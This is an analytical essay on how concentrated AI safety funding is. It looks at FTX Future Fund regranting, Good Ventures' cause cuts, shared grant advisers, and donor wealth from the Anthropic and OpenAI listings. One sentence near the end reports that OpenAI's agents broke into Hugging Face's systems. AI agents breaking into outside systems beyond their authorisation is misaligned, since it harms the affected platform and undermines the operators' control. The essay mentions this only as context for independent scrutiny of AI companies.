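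We can judge Lightcone Commons' neutrality better by how much money goes through evaluators Habryka did not choose than by its rules. If donors bring their own evaluators and follow their recommendations, the platform will let separate grantmakers share applications and costs while making their own decisions. If nearly all the money follows evaluators Habryka chose, the platform will work more like an SFF panel with several donors, and Habryka will have more influence over the range of funded work than anyone except perhaps Tallinn.

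## When a donor fails or withdraws: the FTX Future Fund and Good Ventures

A donor who lets other people choose every grant can still change what gets funded by running out of money, ruling out whole kinds of work, or appointing new people to choose. The FTX Future Fund gave budgets to more than a hundred people in 2022 and ran out of money before the end of the year. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding several causes, although the staff who recommended its grants stayed in their jobs.

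### A hundred regrantors

The charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund in late February 2022. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects by supporting work on AI, pandemics and several other causes. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

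The Future Fund's staff thought that large funders often miss the best opportunities, so they decided to spend part of the money through regrantors. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 people, who typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars each to spend within about six months. In early April the staff expanded the programme to more than 100 regrantors, some with budgets as small as $100,000. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that they set aside over $100 million for the trial. At least 50 other people, called grant recommenders, had no budgets but could propose grants on a short form.

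A regrantor found a project, dealt with the recipient and sent the staff a recommendation. The staff screened the project for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the wider community, usually within 72 hours, and approved the grant unless they found a problem. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to pay him to work full-time on biosecurity policy. The staff approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to turn down a law firm.

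The staff also chose grants themselves, some from an open call for applications and some from their own ideas. By June 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments (the amounts are rounded, so they do not add up exactly):

| Who chose | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
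| Staff, from their own ideas | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Whole fund | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The regrantors chose most of the grants but directed less than a quarter of the money, and more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant. The staff had directed over three-quarters of the total, so if they count as one decider, the effective number of deciders was at most about 1.7.

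In AI, the regrantors mattered much more. They made 60 of the 76 grants and directed about half of the money. Their grants included $5 million for the research nonprofit Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, mostly on AI safety.

According to Beckstead and colleagues, most of the regrants went to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about. By contrast, the staff had expected the best of their own ideas to get funding from someone else anyway. The regrantors seem to have been more useful for finding projects than for overruling the staff, who would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement. The remaining grants, worth around $6 million, depended on trusting the regrantor.

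The staff also gave more money to regrantors whose work they liked. Part of a regrantor's pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started. Regrantors therefore had a reason to predict the staff's preferences, much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculators do to predict the panel's.

When it launched its regranting programme, the FTX Future Fund did not plan to publish a list of regrantors. The fund rejected 96 percent of the more than 1,700 applications to its open call, and the rejected applicants had no directory of regrantors to try next.

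### The collapse

The staff planned to review the programme when the trial ended in the autumn. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million across all its grants. FTX collapsed in early November, and the fund's team resigned on 10 November. They wrote in an open letter that the fund would apparently be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Having more than a hundred grantmakers did not protect recipients, because all the grants depended on FTX.

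It is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached recipients by then. The damage to each recipient depended on how much the fund still owed it and whether it had other funders. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from another of Bankman-Fried's charities, Building a Stronger Future, and learned that payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Fortune reported that ProPublica's leaders told staff they would continue the work with other money. SecureBio, which had won $1.2 million in the Future Fund's open call, later received grants from the AI Safety Fund. A researcher living on a small grant would have found it much harder to continue if a payment never came.

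Small grants were also harder to replace than their cost suggests. In June, 119 of the fund's 262 grants were for less than $50,000, and together these totaled about $2 million. Another donor could easily have afforded that, but would have needed someone to assess up to 119 recipients. Regrantors had found 110 of them and could have vouched for many, but no longer had any money to give.

The collapse could also hurt other grantmakers. The Future Fund had awarded Longview Philanthropy $15 million for grants that Longview's own staff would choose. Although Longview made its own decisions, that part of its budget relied on the same fortune as the regrantors.

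The fund does not appear to have published its planned review. The best evidence on the regranting programme is still a report its own staff wrote partway through. They thought most of the grants looked reasonable, but could not yet know how the projects would turn out.

### Good Ventures stops funding some causes

While the Future Fund existed, a project that Good Ventures did not want to support could approach another large donor. Moskovitz later recalled that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a plurality of donors, and that he became fixated on the problem as soon as it was gone. He also discussed Bankman-Fried in an essay on his giving, *Works in Progress: The Long Journey to Doing Good Better*, which the EA Forum's *Dustin Moskovitz* page lists under February 2024.

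Later that year Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes", which together made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one programme. It also no longer planned to expand into new causes in the near term. It said that it had grown too quickly and that each additional cause took a lot of its leaders' time and energy, which they wanted to spend on work they felt more committed to. Good Ventures apologised to the affected grantees, told them the decision did not reflect the value of their work, and hoped that other donors would take over some of it.

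The announcement did not list the causes. Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, gave one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund: research on whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, a subject known in the field as digital minds. Others who knew about the changes listed the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp.

Moskovitz also wanted to stop supporting much of the rationalist community, the intellectual circle around LessWrong. He thought its habit of judging ideas separately from their associations made room for views he found objectionable. He wrote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective giving, that he could not control which norms others chose, but could control "whether I fuel it".

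A cut of less than 5 percent was small for Good Ventures, but a cause that received 1 percent of the funder's money could still depend on it for most of its budget. Organisations in that cause could lose most of their funding even while Good Ventures increased its total giving.

### Why Moskovitz set limits

Funding a cause took Moskovitz's energy, attention and political influence as well as his money, and he had less of the first three to spare. Many people who read the announcement assumed he was protecting his reputation, which he thought was too narrow an explanation. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had long considered without becoming convinced that it deserved money that could help chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

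Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money did. He wrote that he no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform used by someone he loathed. He also worried that the wider movement was becoming less attractive to other donors as it took on more unusual causes.

One commenter suggested that Good Ventures could give a large sum to an independent regrantor and tell critics that it did not control the decisions. Moskovitz had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that critics would still blame him. In 2019, for example, his and his wife's philanthropy funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city held this against Moskovitz, even though the grant was for unrelated work and he had not voted for Boudin.

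A donor with this experience may find it hard to leave regrantors alone. The Future Fund's staff dealt with the same worry by screening every regrant, which worked well enough for a trial of a few months. Over a decade, a donor could accumulate many grants like the one in San Francisco.

### What the staff would have done

Open Philanthropy's staff would probably have kept funding at least some of this work. Good Ventures stated that it had made the decision, not the staff. Berger wrote that his colleagues had been interested in exploring digital minds and would now face more constraints on what they could fund. Moskovitz said he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much", which suggests that he had been paying for work the staff believed in more than he did. He also told Oliver Habryka, who objected to the cuts, that many people at Open Philanthropy agreed with Habryka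 rather than with him.

An anonymous commenter who had talked to people close to the leadership suspected that some senior staff also wanted to drop certain areas. This is hearsay, and it does not fit digital minds very well, since the staff began working out how to fund that area again once Good Ventures was willing.

The change would not have shown up in the effective numbers of donors and deciders, because Good Ventures was still the main donor and the same staff still chose its grants. It would not have shown up among rejected grants either, since staff have little reason to investigate proposals they know the donor will not fund.

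The decision also affected people working on other causes. Habryka reported that staff and grantees had become more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had an unintended chilling effect and promised to try to reduce it. Grantees who do not know a donor's exact limits may avoid work that the donor would have funded.

### Which causes found other donors

The withdrawal gave Open Philanthropy a stronger reason to look for other donors. Berger called the field's reliance on one funder a structural risk and brought forward plans to advise other philanthropists. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes the start of the organisation's second decade as a major change of direction. New donors arrived, but they gave mostly to global health, and not necessarily to the causes that Good Ventures had left.

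Longview became another funder of work on digital minds by setting up its Digital Sentience Fund. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was also willing to support this work. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy and some research on the long-term future, case by case. Organisations in these areas had waited more than a year for the main donor to change its mind, and some still could not be sure which projects it would accept.

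Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, survived and launched Lightcone Commons in 2026. It is harder to tell what happened to the other affected grantees, because Good Ventures notified them privately and outsiders have no complete list.

By 2026 Moskovitz was increasing his giving. A commenter in *Eric Dalva's Quick Takes*, a forum thread, quoted him as saying that budgets were "surging" across all categories. Moskovitz and Tuna write in *Our Story* that they have intended since 2011 to give away the vast majority of their wealth. Good Ventures has been working towards a rate of giving that would use up its money. If Moskovitz and Tuna succeed, grantees will eventually lose Good Ventures too, but they should have far more time to prepare than the Future Fund's grantees did.

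### Other donors were free to step in

Donors can reasonably set limits on what they fund. Moskovitz argued that his power over Open Philanthropy came from the lack of other donors, not from its formal structure. He was willing to leave its board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. Good Ventures had also invited other donors to step in. On this view, critics were blaming Moskovitz and Cari Tuna for limiting their support when nearly every other wealthy person gave these causes nothing. Donors may also be less willing to try funding an unusual cause if they expect to be obliged to fund it forever.

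This is a good answer to the charge that Good Ventures wronged its grantees, but the field still depends just as much on one couple's convictions. Other donors needed advice and needed to know which causes had lost support. Several people who wanted to help asked for a list. Berger offered his staff's help, and Moskovitz hoped that Open Philanthropy would eventually serve several important donors with different priorities.

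Habryka doubted that the staff could advise a new donor without worrying about how the grants would reflect on Good Ventures. He thought a new donor with more than about $200 million to give should hire some of the staff away and set up a separate organisation. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building funding platforms meant to attract other donors. Moskovitz said he was sorry if that had happened, because he too wanted more donors in the field.

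Longview's fund for digital sentience shows that other donors could step in, at least where an adviser was ready to find them and choose grants. People working on a cause without such an adviser would have had to wait for a donor who already understood it.

### Choosing new deciders

Good Ventures' main advisers exist partly because of its founders' choices. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when the couple started, there was no infrastructure for donors with a lot of money and no fixed ideas about where to give it, so they helped build some. The Future Fund's staff created grantmakers much faster, increasing the number of regrantors from about 20 to more than 100 in roughly six weeks. Donors who can create grantmakers this quickly can also remove them by not renewing their budgets.

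Moskovitz is now trying out new people to guide his grants on a small scale. Manifund lists him among the initial funders of Lightcone Commons, where he planned to give about $5 million in the first round. The platform's founder is one of his sharpest critics, and its evaluators include prominent members of the community he had decided to stop supporting. If he follows their advice, he could again fund some work that he ruled out in 2024, though Lightcone Commons lets donors restrict the kinds of organisation they fund.

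Decisions about the couple's money would still be highly concentrated. If Good Ventures gave $1 billion to AI safety in a year through Coefficient, and Moskovitz divided another $10 million equally among seven new evaluators, the effective number of deciders for the couple's AI money would rise from 1 to about 1.02.

Someone may soon have to decide how to spend a much larger fortune. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in the AI company Anthropic, and in early 2025 they transferred their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from its sale. Moskovitz told The New York Times that they had invested to promote safety and that Anthropic should slow down, according to the article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders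 cannot tell who controls the money or whether Coefficient's staff will advise on it.

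## New donors from AI companies and the advisers they share

Shares in Anthropic, an AI company that Moskovitz and Tuna invested in early, began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and about half of its 5,300 employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they donate. The foundation that controls Anthropic's rival OpenAI is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. These donors could spend many times as much as Good Ventures, but little of their money has reached any charity yet.

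### What donors have pledged and what they have paid

Anthropic has put 5 percent of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a company it owns, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Its employees have also pledged shares. For each share pledged, Anthropic adds three if the employee joined early and one if they joined more recently. The table values the Anthropic shares at $83 each, the price investors paid in the initial sale. The figure for employees is scaled down from an estimate by the news site TechCrunch.

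| Source of money | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion at the end of 2025 | Already making grants |

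The founders' pledges are the largest of the Anthropic sums and the least certain. Anthropic describes them in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when, how much or to whom they will give. The Public Benefit Fund already has its shares, but Anthropic has not explained how it will govern the fund. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company named AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the fund and expects much of its AI safety research to continue in-house. Independent AI safety groups may therefore get very little from the fund.

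AI safety groups have received little of the money Anthropic has committed so far. By November 2026 the company had promised $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. Apart from its contributions to the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, its clearest support for AI safety is $40 million for Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts the $40 million as policy spending rather than charity.

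Anthropic's accounts can make the giving look further along than it is. Before the listing, the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense that Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats as an early sign of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. A company can record such an expense when it hands over shares, long before any charity has cash to spend.

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025 and $167 billion at the end, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of the year-end total, $140.2 billion was equity in OpenAI and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, so almost none was cash. The foundation gave about $41 million to over 200 organisations that year, or 0.025 percent of its year-end assets. That percentage is a poor guide to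 its intentions, because OpenAI did not complete the restructuring that made the foundation rich until October.

Its giving has since grown quickly. In the eight months to early December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation does not appear to have published how much of this went to AI safety. It says it has programmes for life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience", the last of which supports technical ways of reducing AI's risks. Some of the money clearly went to other causes. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits that provide community services, arts and journalism. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board, which may lead it to spend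 more on safety.

Forecasts of future giving are far larger. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes after both companies go public. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million to $1 billion a year. If 10 percent did, the gain would be $3.7 billion to $10 billion. The amount AI safety receives therefore depends more on its share of the giving than on where in Ransohoff's range the total falls.

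80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists had spent under $5 billion in total on AI safety by mid-2026 and suggests that the new donors could give that much every year. That would require 5 to 14 percent of the money in Ransohoff's forecast to go to AI safety. This is possible, since hundreds of people at the two companies care about the subject, but 80,000 Hours has incentives to be optimistic. Its guide encourages readers to become grantmakers, its main funder is Coefficient, and the guide's author used to work there.

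### Thousands of donors with little time

According to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic's employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day of trading. Many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring. If about 2,650 employees have pledged the $23 billion that TechCrunch estimated at $95 a share, the average pledge is close to $9 million. Early employees probably account for most of the total, but many others could still give more than the $100,000 a year that Longview asks of private clients, or the $250,000 a year for which Coefficient designs its custom portfolios.

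In principle, this would greatly reduce donor concentration. It would also reduce decision concentration if these few thousand people each chose their own grants, but most have demanding jobs at a fast-growing company. They may find it easier to put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that lets donors give now and choose the recipients later. Anthropic works with companies that provide these accounts, which have no annual payout requirement.

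Adam Nash, who runs one of those companies, Daffy, says he expects the new donors to give faster than earlier generations (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Daffy benefits if they open accounts there. The historian Benjamin Soskis also sees reasons for this generation to act more urgently, but notes that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

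Charities in other fields hope for the same money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who directs the Wild Animal Initiative, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects midsize donors to matter a great deal to animal causes. An employee choosing between animals, global health and AI safety, and then between projects within each, has more to learn than a donor who has already picked a cause. That makes an adviser more useful and probably more influential.

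### How one adviser's view reaches many donors

By May 2026 Coefficient was advising dozens of AI safety funders besides Good Ventures, and Muehlhauser wrote that most of the money donors hoped to give depended on a tiny number of advisers. Suppose 30 donors give equal amounts, and 20 follow one adviser, five follow another and five follow a third. The effective number of deciders is then 2, compared with 30 for donors.

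The donors in this example may never discuss their giving with each other. Each receives a recommendation, perhaps asks some questions, and approves it. If their adviser has doubts about an applicant, the 20 donors may never see the proposal. The applicant sees 20 separate donors and may not know that one person's opinion determines access to all of them.

Advisers also have to choose projects that donors will accept. 80,000 Hours tells grantmakers who need a donor's approval to make an especially clear and "legible" case for each grant. An adviser with 20 clients will find it easier to recommend a project that most of those clients can understand quickly. So even an adviser who likes strange, technical ideas may recommend the same straightforward projects to everyone.

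One funder's rejection can also influence donors who have never used its advice. Grantmakers worry about adverse selection, the risk that projects still seeking money are those that other funders rejected for good reasons. 80,000 Hours advises grantmakers to find out whether others passed on a proposal and, if so, to consider whether they agree with the reasons. But a new funder with little time may decline a project simply because Coefficient's experienced staff rejected it.

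Berger said in a public discussion in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that there was plenty of room for other organisations and approaches, and that he did not expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". Whether he is right depends partly on whether new donors can find other advisers.

### Shared advisers, shared sources and former colleagues

Two funders can influence each other's decisions without sharing an adviser. They may ask the same expert about an applicant, or employ people who used to work together. These links are weaker than a shared adviser, because each funder still makes its own decision.

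Suppose three donors each rely on an adviser who overlooks a good project 40 percent of the time. If they share one adviser, all three miss the project 40 percent of the time. If they use separate advisers whose mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time.

Now suppose the three grantmakers work separately but consult the same expert, who wrongly dismisses a quarter of good projects. None of those projects gets funded. Each grantmaker also misses 20 percent of the good projects the expert approves, independently of the others. Each then misses 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 40 percent of good projects, as before, but all three miss the same 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2³ = 25.6 percent.

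Three former colleagues might share a blind spot that hides one good project in ten from all of them, but otherwise judge independently. If each still missed 40 percent of good projects overall, all three would miss about 13 percent of good projects.

| Link between the three grantmakers | Good projects that all three miss |
|---|---|
| They are the same adviser | 40% |
| They consult the same expert | 26% |
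| They used to work together | 13% |
| None | 6% |

The example's inputs are invented, and former colleagues who think very much alike could produce worse results than strangers who consult the same expert. But separate grantmakers can at least disagree with the expert or with each other. In the example, an applicant always has a better chance with separate grantmakers than with a single adviser they have to convince.

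### The same people at different funders

Two members of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 panel, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons, where Tallinn, Moskovitz and other donors can follow their advice. If several do, the two will be shared advisers, and their opinion of an applicant they turned down in 2025 may now affect several donors instead of one.

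This is not necessarily bad for the donors, since both men have read many applications and can remember which ones went well. But donors lose out if they choose these two because they are familiar and never look at the other evaluators.

Some funders are connected more weakly, through staff who used to work together. Julian Hazell, now head of AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation, previously worked at Coefficient. While there, he noticed that training fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start one focused on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a Coefficient grant persuaded it to go ahead.

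Hazell probably brought some methods, contacts and opinions about particular grantees with him from Coefficient. But he no longer needs approval from Coefficient's managers, so he can support a project they have rejected. His move may even have made the field's decisions less concentrated, because Astralis gained an experienced grantmaker. Jacob Trefethen also left Coefficient, to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on life sciences, and Lowe Lundin left Astralis to run the Transformative AI Fund.

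In a small field, nearly every experienced grantmaker will have worked with some of the others. A donor who refused to hire any of them would have to start with advisers who knew much less about the applicants. A better test of independence is whether funders whose advisers used to work together approve different projects, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing what each funder rejected.

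### The Astralis and Macroscopic call

In autumn 2026 Hazell and Oscar Delaney drafted *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation's call for proposals on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. The call offers around $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Astralis runs it with Macroscopic, the Swiss funder. It has six named advisers, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the policy researchers Markus Anderljung and Robert Trager.

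The drafters had considerable influence before anyone applied, because they chose the subject and described the work they wanted, such as building these countries' bargaining power, using it to make AI safer, and helping the US and China to coordinate. A researcher with a different idea might not apply, or might reshape it to fit. Advisers influence what people propose if the funders ask them to comment on a draft, and who gets funded if they are asked to score applications.

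Because the two funders work together, an applicant can also reach both through one form, which takes under an hour if they already have an idea. The applicant then risks being rejected by both at once, unless either funder reconsiders the project outside the call. But Astralis does not normally take unsolicited requests, so the call gives outsiders a chance they would not otherwise have.

The call also shows how funders can draw on the same information. To support its prediction that AI able to automate AI research will probably arrive within a decade, it cites analyses from Redwood Research and 80,000 Hours, both of which Coefficient funds. It also cites research Coefficient published on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Coefficient, Hazell's former employer, had listed policy work in neglected countries among the gaps it wanted founders to fill, so it and his current employer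 agree about some of what the field needs.

None of this makes Coefficient an adviser to Astralis, which can read Coefficient's research and still pick grantees that Coefficient would not. As a European donor, Astralis is also better placed than Coefficient for some of this work. A funder that shares a priority with a larger one can still widen the range of funded work if the larger funder has not found the right people or would be an awkward sponsor.

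### If grantmakers are scarce, why can part-timers move millions?

In his job advertisement for grantmakers, Muehlhauser wrote that he expected a new hire to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer person, he wrote, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied.

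Coefficient's growth gives his claim some support. Hazell, while still working there, reported that its technical team had roughly tripled in a year, that its grants had grown almost as much, and that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding every good project, its new staff would have had to accept worse ones. But the team was judging its own grants, so his report is better evidence that a larger staff can give away more money than that the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones.

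Scott Alexander was not convinced, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars using what he called common-sense models of which organisations seem good and underfunded. He argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it is too difficult for part-timers, the fund does more harm than good and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be useful while Coefficient was desperate for staff and good organisations still needed money. He disclosed that, as an occasional recommender, he had a personal interest in the answer.

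Muehlhauser answered that most of the additional staff time, at least on his team, would go into identifying gaps in the field and creating projects to fill them. As far as he knew, nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants were made in response to applications, which takes far less time and knowledge of the field. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls the slower method active grantmaking, which can also include designing a new funding programme or persuading an existing grantee to take on a new kind of work.

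This largely resolves Alexander's dilemma. A part-timer can judge whether an established group would use another $1 million well, but would struggle to invent an organisation and recruit its founder in a few weeks. It does not explain why established groups should have to wait for Coefficient's staff to have time to reconsider them. Temporary recommenders could do much of that work, leaving permanent staff free to create projects. The shortage seems to be worst for active grantmaking, and donors who only want to give more to good organisations may not need such scarce advisers.

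Alexander also questioned whom Coefficient was willing to hire. Hazell had told him that it needed people with perhaps six or more years of experience, and Alexander thought the advertisement should say so to keep many people from wasting time applying. Muehlhauser disagreed with Hazell. His team had hired four generalists straight from university or around graduate school, and he said all four had directed a lot of money and helped to set strategy within 18 months. The team could take on only as many such people as its experienced managers could supervise.

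Another commenter pointed out that all four new grantmakers had gone to Harvard or Oxford. This suggests that they came through similar networks, though it doesn't mean they agree about AI. Someone else, who wanted to fund research on increasing human intelligence, messaged a couple of people at Coefficient to ask whether it was worth applying and received no reply. Coefficient may have had good reasons not to reply, but a funder that hires mainly for its existing priorities can add many grantmakers without considering many new kinds of project.

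Hiring can also change who makes funding decisions. If Coefficient recruits someone who would otherwise have advised donors independently, its capacity grows but the field loses a potential second opinion. If the recruit would otherwise have left the field, there is no such loss, and Coefficient may train someone who, like Hazell, later works elsewhere. One critic in the discussion objected to Coefficient monopolising talent for a different reason, arguing that its incentives might be fundamentally broken, for example by too much concern for prestige.

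### Fortunes that rise and fall together

Even if the new donors use different advisers, their wealth may fall at the same time because it depends on Anthropic's share price. On the first day of trading, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's fund, the employees' pledges and the company's match were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. Four days later the price had fallen to $87.64, and the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. The $12 billion drop is larger than all philanthropic giving to AI safety to date, which 80,000 Hours estimates at under $5 billion.

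Forecasts depend on the same share prices. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Berger runs an organisation that hopes to advise many of these donors, so he is not a neutral forecaster. Anthropic has since listed, which meets one of his two conditions, but the value of the wealth still depends on the market.

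An effective number can be adjusted for this exposure. Suppose n donors give equal amounts and their fortunes are equally volatile. Let ρ be the correlation between any two fortunes, where 0 means that they move independently and 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The number of unrelated fortunes that would make total giving equally stable is:

N = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten donors with unrelated fortunes count as ten independent donors. If the correlation between their fortunes is 0.8, they count as 10 / 8.2, or about 1.2, and a thousand such donors count as only 1.25. The 0.8 is hypothetical, but employees who all hold shares in one company probably have highly correlated fortunes until they sell. Adding more of them makes funding more secure against one person's death or change of mind, but does little to protect it from a fall in Anthropic's share price.

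The Public Benefit Fund is even more sensitive to a rising share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline. If the baseline is the $83 sale price, the next addition could come near $124.50. The fund's original shares would then be worth about $105 billion and the new ones about $42 billion, so a 50 percent rise in the share price would have more than doubled the fund's value.

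Donors can reduce their exposure by selling shares and holding the proceeds in other assets. Employees should be able to start selling on a large scale in spring, while the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all their shares. Selling would be harder for the OpenAI Foundation, because its stake also matters to its relationship with the company. Established donors may not do much to offset this exposure if, as Chen suspects, Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied to AI.

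A crash would also come at a bad time for groups that investigate AI companies. Redwood Research was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient, and Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Share prices can fall because of competition or high interest rates while AI systems keep improving, so a crash would not necessarily leave less to scrutinise, though it might if it slowed AI development.

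Donors who hold shares in AI companies may also hesitate to fund work that would lower their value. The OpenAI Foundation's assets consist almost entirely of its interest in OpenAI, so a successful campaign for strict limits on AI development could shrink the endowment that paid for it. Anthropic's employees face the same conflict on a smaller scale. This conflict need not determine what donors fund. Anthropic has paid for advocacy of AI safeguards, and Moskovitz has called for the company to slow down. But donors can fund such campaigns more freely once they have sold their shares.

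## Counting donors and grantmakers across the field

The 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's funder digest opens with a table of thirteen AI safety funders. For each funder, the table shows how much it gave in 2025, an estimate for 2026, the number of full-time staff who work on AI safety, and the estimated 2026 giving per staff member. Many of the figures are guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) | Staff | 2026 money per staff member ($ million) |
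|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 | 83 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 | 11 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | 11 | 9 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | 12 | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 | 6 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 | 23 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
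| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Transformative AI Fund and its predecessor | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 | 13 |

These are mostly deciding bodies, not donors. Good Ventures has no row because its money appears under Coefficient, and Tallinn has no row either.

If each row counts as one decider, the effective number of deciders was 1.85 in 2025, when Coefficient directed 72 percent of the money. For 2026, Coefficient's share falls to 54 percent and the effective number rises to 3.0. Even if a thousand tiny funders shared the other 46 percent, instead of the current twelve, the effective number would rise only to 3.4.

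### How reliable the figures are

Most of the rise from 1.85 to 3.0 comes from four uncertain estimates. The OpenAI Foundation was finalising just over $130 million of grants for AI resilience in June but had not published the list by November. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to $100m", but that includes causes such as animal welfare. Astralis had "mobilized" over $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by the end of the year. Its goal for 2027 is to make $100 million in grants, so the 2026 figure may include money raised but not yet granted.

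If the OpenAI Foundation stopped at $130 million and Astralis at $60 million, while Longview and Macroscopic only repeated their 2025 giving, the effective number for 2026 would be 2.1. The field would be only slightly less concentrated than in 2025.

Coefficient's row is also uncertain. Coefficient Giving puts its 2025 total at $351 million, which would raise that year's effective number to 2.0. For 2026, its public lists showed about $287 million in mid-October, less than it had committed in August alone. The lists left out its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Using the published grants for Coefficient's row would give an effective number of about 6.

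Double counting matters much less. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. Zhang's Tactical Opportunities Fund supplied about two-fifths of the money donated through Manifund by November. The Long-Term Future Fund's last few million dollars are also counted under Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund. Removing all these overlaps would change the 2026 result by less than 0.1.

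These figures omit some funders. Founders Pledge received $10.8 million for its programme on global catastrophic risks in 2025, though not all of that was for AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed $7.1 million in grants. Adding both raises the 2025 effective number to just under 2.0.

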